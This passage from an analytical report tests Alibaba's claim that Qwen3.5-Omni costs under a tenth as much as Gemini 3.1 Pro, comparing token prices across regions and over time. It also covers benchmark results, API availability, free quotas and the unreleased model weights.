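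4. The two models do comparable work.

### Gemini's rates and token counts

On 26 March 2026, four days before Qwen3.5-Omni's launch, Google listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Requests with more than 200,000 input tokens cost $4 and $18. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* still gave the same rates in August, with a single input rate for text, images, video and audio.

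Gemini's input costs 14 yuan per million tokens and its output costs 84, at the rate of 7 yuan to the dollar used for all conversions here. For text input, the claim holds at any rate above 4 yuan to the dollar.

Gemini's token rate for audio is less clear. In April 2025, Google's *Explore audio capabilities with the Gemini API* gave 32 tokens per second. But in October 2026 Google used 25 per second to estimate the cost of its transcription models. Google Cloud also gives 25 "without timestamp" for Gemini 2.0, so the other 7 may be for timestamps. None of these figures is specific to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the calculations below use both rates.

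### The launch price in mainland China

| Item | Gemini 3.1 Pro (yuan) | Plus (yuan) | Plus as a share of Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text input, 1 million tokens | 14 | 0.8 | 5.7% |
| Audio input, 1 million tokens | 14 | 4.96 | 35% |
| Text output, 1 million tokens | 84 | 9.6 | 11.4% |
| One hour of audio input, if Gemini uses 32 tokens per second | 1.61 | 0.125 | 7.8% |
| One hour of audio input, if Gemini uses 25 tokens per second | 1.26 | 0.125 | 9.9% |

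Alibaba's per-token price compares worst with Gemini's on audio input, where it is more than a third as high. But Plus turns an hour of sound into 25,200 tokens, while Gemini turns it into 90,000 or 115,200, so Plus cost less than a tenth as much for the same recording. The margin is tiny at Gemini's lower count of 90,000 tokens (25 per second), where Plus would cost slightly more than a tenth as much if a dollar were worth 6.9 yuan instead of 7.

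A document would have to take 75 percent more tokens in Plus than in Gemini before its input cost in Plus reached a tenth of its cost in Gemini. Token counts for the same text probably don't differ that much between the two models.

Per token, text output from Plus costs slightly more than a tenth as much as Gemini's. However, Google also charges the output rate for the reasoning Gemini generates before its answer, and Plus generates none. If Gemini generates at least 143 reasoning tokens for every 1,000 answer tokens, the answer from Plus costs less than a tenth as much. Gemini probably generates more than that on most hard questions.

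Even without counting the reasoning, a text customer's whole bill was under a tenth of Gemini's if they sent more than two input tokens for each output token. Artificial Analysis assumes three input tokens for each output token when it sorts models into price classes. With that mix, Plus cost 3 yuan per million tokens, 9.5 percent of Gemini's 31.5 yuan. Alibaba could have said "less than a seventeenth" if it meant only text input, so it may have chosen "a tenth" with a similar mix in mind, or because it is a round number.

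The result for video depends on the frame rate. Google Cloud lists 258 tokens per second of video for Gemini 2.0, at one frame per second, plus 25 for sound. If Gemini 3.1 Pro uses the same rates, processing a one-minute clip costs about 0.24 yuan, not counting the answer. At launch, processing a 720p clip of that length with Plus cost 0.031 yuan at its default two frames per second, or 13 percent as much. At one frame per second, it cost about 7 percent as much. Newer Gemini models may count video tokens differently, so this comparison is rougher than the one for text.

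### Outside China, and after the price rise

Google Cloud lists one global price for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Alibaba Cloud charges different prices in Beijing and Singapore. A company outside China choosing between the two in April would have compared Gemini's $2 with Alibaba's Singapore price of $0.40, not its Beijing price of 0.8 yuan.

The next table gives the price of Plus as a percentage of Gemini's. Google charged the same rates in October as in March, so the changes in the percentages all come from Alibaba's prices.

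| Item | Beijing, launch | Outside China, launch | Beijing, November | Singapore, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text input, per token | 5.7 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Audio input, per token | 35 | unknown | 379 | 550 |
| Text output, per token | 11.4 | 40 | 48 | 69 |
| One hour of audio input (Gemini at 32 tokens per second) | 7.8 | unknown | 83 | 120 |
| One hour of audio input (Gemini at 25 tokens per second) | 9.9 | unknown | 106 | 154 |

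The "less than a tenth" claim is false for every known rate outside the first column. The launch price of audio input outside China is unknown, but the claim was almost certainly false there too. If audio cost 6.2 times as much as text, as it did in Beijing, the rate was about $2.48 per million tokens, and an hour of audio cost at least 27 percent of Gemini's price. For the claim to be true, Alibaba would have had to charge less than $0.92 per million tokens.

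The smaller Flash did cost less than a tenth as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro outside China at launch. Its prices of $0.10 for text input and $0.80 for text output were 5 and 7 percent of Gemini's. In November, Flash's prices were 20 and 18 percent of Gemini's.

By November, an hour of audio cost about the same with Plus in Beijing as with Gemini. In Singapore, Plus cost more, so a customer who had chosen Plus in spring to save money on recordings would have paid less by switching to Gemini.

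### Long requests and bulk discounts

Plus accepts at most 196,608 input tokens, so a request that fits in Plus rarely reaches Gemini's higher rate. Long recordings are an exception because Gemini uses many more tokens for them than Plus does. At 32 tokens per second, a recording passes 200,000 tokens in Gemini after about an hour and 44 minutes, and Google then charges the higher rate for the whole request. A two-hour meeting would cost 0.25 yuan with Plus at the launch price, about 4 percent of the 6.45 yuan it would cost with Gemini. Splitting the recording in half would avoid Gemini's higher rate, and Plus would then cost 7.8 percent as much as Gemini.

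The claim was probably false for long documents, even in mainland China. If Plus's input price did rise to 2 yuan for requests above 128,000 tokens, those requests cost 14 percent of Gemini's price.

Discounts can also change the answer. Google halves the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro for batch requests, which customers send in bulk and don't need answered immediately, such as summarising a large archive of recordings. Alibaba Cloud's November price list includes half-price batch requests for several text models but lists none for Qwen-Omni. Compared with Google's batch price, Plus at launch cost 11 percent as much for text input and 16 percent as much for an hour of audio, both more than a tenth.

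### Whether the two models do comparable work

Alibaba's own tests support the comparison for audio and partly for video. These are some of the scores in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*. Speech recognition is scored by word error rate, the percentage of words the model gets wrong, so lower is better.

| Test | What it measures | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plus | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | Understanding speech, music and other sounds | 81.1 | 82.2 | 80.4 |
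| MMAR | Reasoning about audio | 83.7 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| RUL-MuchoMusic | Understanding music | 59.6 | 72.4 | 60.5 |
| VoiceBench | Spoken dialogue | 88.9 | 93.1 | 87.8 |
| LibriSpeech, clean | English speech recognition (errors) | 3.36 | 1.11 | 1.30 |
| KeSpeech | Recognition of Chinese dialects (errors) | 23.67 | 3.46 | 4.47 |
| DailyOmni | Questions about video with sound | 82.7 | 84.6 | 81.8 |
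| VideoMME, with audio | Questions about video with sound | 89.0 | 83.7 | 79.3 |
| Qualcomm IVD | Spoken questions about video | 66.2 | 68.5 | 66.3 |
| OmniGAIA | Using tools to complete tasks | 68.9 | 57.2 | 33.9 |

Plus made fewer errors than Gemini on every speech-recognition test in the report. The gap was largest for Chinese dialects, where Gemini got almost a quarter of the words wrong. A call centre in mainland China would have had good reason to choose Plus even at the same price.

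The Qwen Team's summary that Plus matches Gemini on video with sound is a little generous. Gemini scored higher on five of the eight tests, although one of those leads was only 0.6 points. Abdullahi also noted Gemini's advantages on some video tests and in using tools. The lead in tool use, almost 12 points, matters most to customers who want the model to carry out tasks as well as describe recordings.

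The Qwen Team ran this comparison itself, so the result would be more convincing if an outside tester repeated it. Customers can check speech recognition fairly easily by running a few hours of their own recordings through both models and counting the mistakes.

Flash is weaker. It beat Gemini on most of the speech-recognition tests, but it made more errors on a test of 60 languages, 10.75 percent against 7.32, and scored about half as much on OmniGAIA. Customers outside China could therefore get roughly Gemini's quality or a tenth of its price, but not both from the same size of Qwen3.5-Omni.

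#### Text reasoning

On text, the technical report compares Plus with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus, not with Gemini. Qwen3.5-Plus scored slightly higher on most tests, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where it scored 85.9 and Plus scored 83.9.

Independent results for text are less favorable to Plus than Alibaba's own results for audio. Dataconomy lists Plus at 38.6 on an intelligence index, 97th of 523 models, and at 27.6 for coding, 146th of 429. These scores probably come from Artificial Analysis, which is also the source of Dataconomy's prices.

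Unlike Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons before it answers. This makes its answers more expensive but probably also better, since reasoning usually helps with mathematics, science and programming. For a customer with hard text problems, the price per token is a poor guide to which model is the better buy.

#### Spoken answers

Qwen3.5-Omni can answer in speech, whereas Google Cloud lists text as the only output of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google also says that Gemini's ordinary audio processing takes in audio and returns text. For live conversation, Google's *Audio understanding* refers developers to a separate service, the Live API.

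In March, Gemini customers who wanted speech had to use a model other than 3.1 Pro, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which Google listed at about $0.018 (0.126 yuan) per minute of speech. A minute of speech from Plus cost about 0.046 yuan at launch, 37 percent as much. Google's price was the same in November, when the realtime version of Plus cost about 0.225 yuan per minute in Beijing, nearly twice as much as Google's model. The realtime version of Flash cost 0.080 yuan, about a third less than Google's.

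Comparing Plus with Gemini 3.1 Pro alone therefore leaves out a capability that Gemini lacks, which puts Alibaba at a disadvantage. The claim is still false for speech, because even at the launch price, a spoken answer cost well over a tenth of what Google charged.

### How fair the headline was

Alibaba's claim held up best for a mainland customer making ordinary-sized requests in spring 2026. It was true by a wide margin on the basic input rate, which is the rate AI companies usually advertise. It was also true for an hour of recorded speech, which Plus transcribed at least as well as Gemini. A company that wanted to summarise its recorded meetings could have got roughly the saving it expected from the headline.

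Alibaba compared its home price with Google's global price, and much of the advertised gap came from that choice of market. The headline also gave no sign that the price might be temporary. This matters because a company that started building a service around the model in April could have finished just as the price went up.

The claim was accurate but narrow. It was useful to a company in mainland China with recordings to process that month, but it was a poor guide for anyone abroad or planning a year ahead.

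In October, Google listed the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash at $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens until the end of 2026, when both prices were due to double. The listed prices are about 5.3 and 26 yuan, less than the 7 and 40 yuan that Plus cost in Beijing in November.

The old slogan fits Alibaba's newer model, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, much better. At the prices Alibaba Cloud listed in November, it costs less than a tenth as much per token as Gemini 3.1 Pro for every kind of input and for text output, in both Beijing and Singapore. An hour of audio input in Beijing costs between 1 and 2 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's price. But by then Gemini 3.1 Pro was no longer the obvious model to compare against. Compared with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the new model's input costs about 15 percent as much in Beijing and 21 percent as much in Singapore.

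## What "available" meant: the API, Qwen Chat and the missing weights

Within two days of the launch, customers could call Plus and Flash through the API from Beijing or Singapore. Light, the third size Alibaba announced, was missing from Alibaba Cloud's lists in both April and November, and Alibaba released no weights for any size.

| Sense of "available" | Plus | Flash | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
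| Announced on 30 March | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In the API catalogue on 1 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| On the price list in November | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open to customers abroad | Yes, through Singapore | Yes, through Singapore | No |
| Free API use in early April | Yes | Yes | No |
| Free API use in November | 1 million tokens, Beijing only | No | No |
| Weights released at launch | No | No | No |

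### The status of Light

Light is also missing from the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* and from Alibaba Cloud's November guide.

A program has to give a model's exact name to call it, and none of these documents lists one for Light, so API customers almost certainly never had access to it. Alibaba may have dropped Light, kept it for its own products or delayed its release. A company counting on a third, cheaper size had to use Flash instead.

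### Model names and versions

Alibaba Cloud sells the model under four main names.

| Version | Plus | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | `qwen3.5-omni-plus` | `qwen3.5-omni-flash` |
| Realtime | `qwen3.5-omni-plus-realtime` | `qwen3.5-omni-flash-realtime` |

Each also has a dated form ending in `-2026-03-15`. The dated name always refers to the version of 15 March, while Alibaba Cloud can point the plain name at a newer one. A company that has tested the model might prefer the dated name, so its results don't change without warning.

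Dated versions offer that stability, but they don't support voice cloning and have no free quota. In its April catalogue, Alibaba Cloud advised customers to use the plain names because their rate limits were looser. Alibaba Cloud typically keeps a dated version for only a month after the next one comes out. The November list has no newer version of Qwen3.5-Omni, so the plain names probably still pointed to the March version.

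The realtime version seems to have arrived later than the ordinary one. At launch, The Decoder reported that the Qwen Team said the new conversation features were available through the realtime API, including ignoring background noise and brief interjections, and changing the voice's volume, speed or emotion on request. But on 1 April, the newest realtime model in Alibaba Cloud's catalogue was still the older Qwen3-Omni-Flash. The catalogue may have been out of date, although it already listed the ordinary versions. The first clear sign that the realtime version was on sale is Qwen's product page of 26 July.

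#### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how much a customer can send in a given time, so a model can be on sale and still be impractical for a large job. The limit of 100,000 tokens per minute that Qwen listed for realtime Flash is low for video but ample for speech. Continuous microphone input uses 420 tokens a minute, and a model that speaks half the time uses another 375. At that rate, about 125 people could talk to the model at once, if earlier parts of each conversation don't count towards the limit again.

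### Regions

In April, Alibaba Cloud had six modes for running its models, including some that kept all computing inside the United States or the European Union. It offered text models such as Qwen3.5-Flash in Europe and Hong Kong, but Qwen3.5-Omni was available only in Beijing and Singapore, as it still was in November.

Customers abroad, in Paris or Chicago for example, could use the model through the Singapore service. But a European company that had to keep its recordings inside the EU could not, because the service stores data in Singapore and may process it in other countries.

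The successor, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, solves only part of this problem. Alibaba Cloud also sells it from Frankfurt and Virginia, but under a "Global" scope, which in the April catalogue meant that data stayed in the chosen region while computing could run anywhere in the world.

### Free use of the API

In April, all calls were free during the preview. The catalogue also listed 1 million free tokens per model for customers of the Singapore service and none for customers in mainland China. By November, free tokens were available only in Beijing, with 1 million each for Plus and realtime Plus and none for Flash, the size a customer on a small budget would be more likely to choose.

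One million tokens is enough to process almost 40 hours of recordings with Plus, not counting the instructions and answers. A customer trying out the model could run the same few hours of calls through it several times with different instructions before paying anything.

The quota lasts 90 days from the day the customer activates Model Studio, the model is released or an application is approved, whichever is latest. A company that already had an account in March would normally have lost the quota by the end of June. In November it was therefore mainly for new customers in mainland China. Anyone testing the model from abroad paid from the first token.

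### How a call works

Alibaba Cloud's guide gives a complete example, in which a program asks Plus who it is and saves the spoken reply. It takes five steps:

1. The customer activates Model Studio, chooses a region and creates an API key there.
2. The customer copies the web address that will receive the requests. At launch there was one shared address per region. By November the guide gave each workspace, a division of a customer's account, an address of its own.
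3. The customer installs a free software library from OpenAI. Alibaba Cloud accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a program written for an OpenAI model needs few changes beyond a new address, key and model name.
4. The program sends the question, asks for both text and audio, and picks one of the model's 55 voices (in the example, "Tina").
5. The reply arrives in small pieces, first text and then sound. The program joins the pieces of sound and saves them as an audio file.

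The spoken reply lasts a little under seven seconds, and the whole exchange costs about 0.02 yuan at the November price in Beijing.

Programs that use Qwen3.5-Omni must receive the reply in pieces, which is called streaming. A program that asks for the whole reply at once gets an error. This change is small but easy to miss when moving an existing service from another model.

#### Sending recordings

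A program can put a recording directly into an API request only if the encoded file is under 10 MB. Encoding makes files about a third larger, so the original can be up to about 7.5 MB, or roughly eight minutes of ordinary MP3 audio. For larger files, the customer has to put the recording at a web address that Alibaba Cloud can reach, where the limit is 2 GB.

This could be awkward for a bank or a hospital that doesn't want its calls on the open internet, even briefly. Either one could instead cut each recording into short files and send up to 250 of them in one request.

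The customer's program has to resend the earlier conversation with each follow-up question, so asking three questions about an hour-long meeting one after another means paying for its audio three times. It is cheaper to ask all three in the first request.

#### Changing recommendations

On 31 March, Alibaba Cloud recommended Qwen3.5-Omni for analysing long videos, summarising meetings, writing captions, moderating content and live interaction. By November, it was recommending the model's successor for most of these tasks, although customers could still use Qwen3.5-Omni for all of them.

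### Qwen Chat and the public demos

A short conversation in Qwen Chat could give someone a rough idea of how well the model understood them, but it was a poor guide to how the model would work in a product. Model Studio customers choose the model size, region, voice and video frame resolution, and they get a token count with every answer, which a company needs to estimate its bill.

The two services also need separate checks on privacy and continued access. Model Studio's rules on where it stores data apply to the API and may not protect a recording that a company gives to Qwen Chat. Alibaba Cloud still sold the model in November, but Qwen Chat may not have still offered it then.

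The Qwen Team showed what the model could do in several demonstrations, which The Decoder described:

- Plus built a working snake game from a spoken description and a video clip. The team said that it had not trained the model specifically to do this.
- The model went through a three-minute lion documentary scene by scene, noting every speaker, cut and sound.
- It found violent scenes in video games and listed them in a table with times and risk levels, as a moderation team might want.

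Alibaba Cloud's launch guide also includes a sample description of a clip, about 15 seconds long, in which a man walks down a rainy street at night. The description includes a neon sign that reads "Nice" and the last two letters of another sign. The clip ends with a burnt page in a puddle, and the writing on it is described as too damaged to read. That is a good sign, because a model that invents text it can't see would be risky for moderation or record-keeping.

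But Alibaba chose all of these examples, so they show what the model can do at its best, not how often it fails. A customer would learn more by testing the model on ten of their own recordings, including a few with bad sound.

#### Hosted demos

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* also links to two online demos, one on Hugging Face and one on ModelScope. Both are best known as sites where developers share AI models, Hugging Face internationally and the Alibaba-backed ModelScope mainly in China.

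Qwen3.5-Omni appears on Hugging Face as a hosted demo, which doesn't mean Alibaba released the model for download. A hosted demo is a web page connected to a model running on the operator's computers. Visitors can send a question or a recording and get an answer, but they never receive the model's files, and they lose access if the operator switches the demo off.

### The missing weights

Alibaba did release the weights of the previous generation, Qwen3-Omni, which dates from September 2025. Qwen's page on Hugging Face has commands for downloading the weights and installing the software to run them. A company that followed those instructions had its own copy, which kept working whatever Alibaba did later.

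Alibaba published neither weights nor a licence for Qwen3.5-Omni, which The Decoder called a departure from earlier Qwen releases. Alibaba did publish a technical report, as it did for the successor with *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), but a report does not let anyone run the model.

Alibaba already kept some of its models closed before Qwen3.5-Omni. In February, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen3.5* that one of the first two models in the Qwen3.5 series had open weights and the other was proprietary. With Qwen3.5-Omni, the closed models had no open version alongside them.

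#### Possible reasons

The Decoder's report gives no explanation from Alibaba. It does note that Junyang Lin, who had led the development of the Qwen models, had just announced his departure at the time, and that several other senior staff had also left, reportedly over a reorganisation. The change of leadership may have led to a change of policy, but this is only a guess.

A commercial motive seems more likely. Alibaba Cloud earns money when customers call the model on its machines. If the weights had been public, other companies could have run the same model and charged less, so it would have been much harder to raise the price of text input from 0.8 yuan to 7 yuan.

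#### What customers lost

Few customers would have run Plus themselves even if they could. The technical report puts the model at hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Willison lists the open Qwen3.5 model, which has 397 billion parameters, at 807 GB, or about 2 GB per billion parameters. At that rate, even a model with 200 billion parameters would take up about 400 GB. Five high-end 80 GB graphics chips could not hold that and still have room for working memory. Flash is much smaller than Plus, but Alibaba has not published its exact size.

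Most customers would have benefited indirectly, from competition between hosts. Some resellers do offer Qwen3.5-Omni, but they don't provide that competition. EmpirioLabs' *Qwen3.5 Omni Flash API* names Alibaba Cloud in Singapore as the provider and describes the service as a "Proprietary Endpoint", so it appears to pass requests on to Alibaba. EmpirioLabs' input prices for Plus in August matched Alibaba Cloud's. It limits Flash answers to 32,768 tokens, half of Alibaba Cloud's limit.

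When the price went up, customers could therefore pay more or switch to a different model. Switching means retesting, rewriting instructions and, if the service speaks to its users, perhaps finding a new voice.

Customers also depend on Alibaba Cloud to keep the model running. In March, the company told users of the older Qwen-Omni-Turbo that it had stopped updating that series and advised them to switch to a newer one. By November, Turbo was no longer on the Qwen-Omni price list. Alibaba Cloud could also drop Qwen3.5-Omni, and customers would have no copy to run themselves.

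A company that must keep recordings on its own machines can still use the open Qwen3-Omni. It has 30 billion parameters, so its weights should take up about 60 GB and fit on one 80 GB chip. But it recognises speech in only 11 languages, compared with 74 for Qwen3.5-Omni, and its context is about an eighth as long. It could be good enough for short recordings in Chinese or English, but a company with three-hour meetings or callers who speak Hindi would have to send its audio to Alibaba or choose another developer's model.
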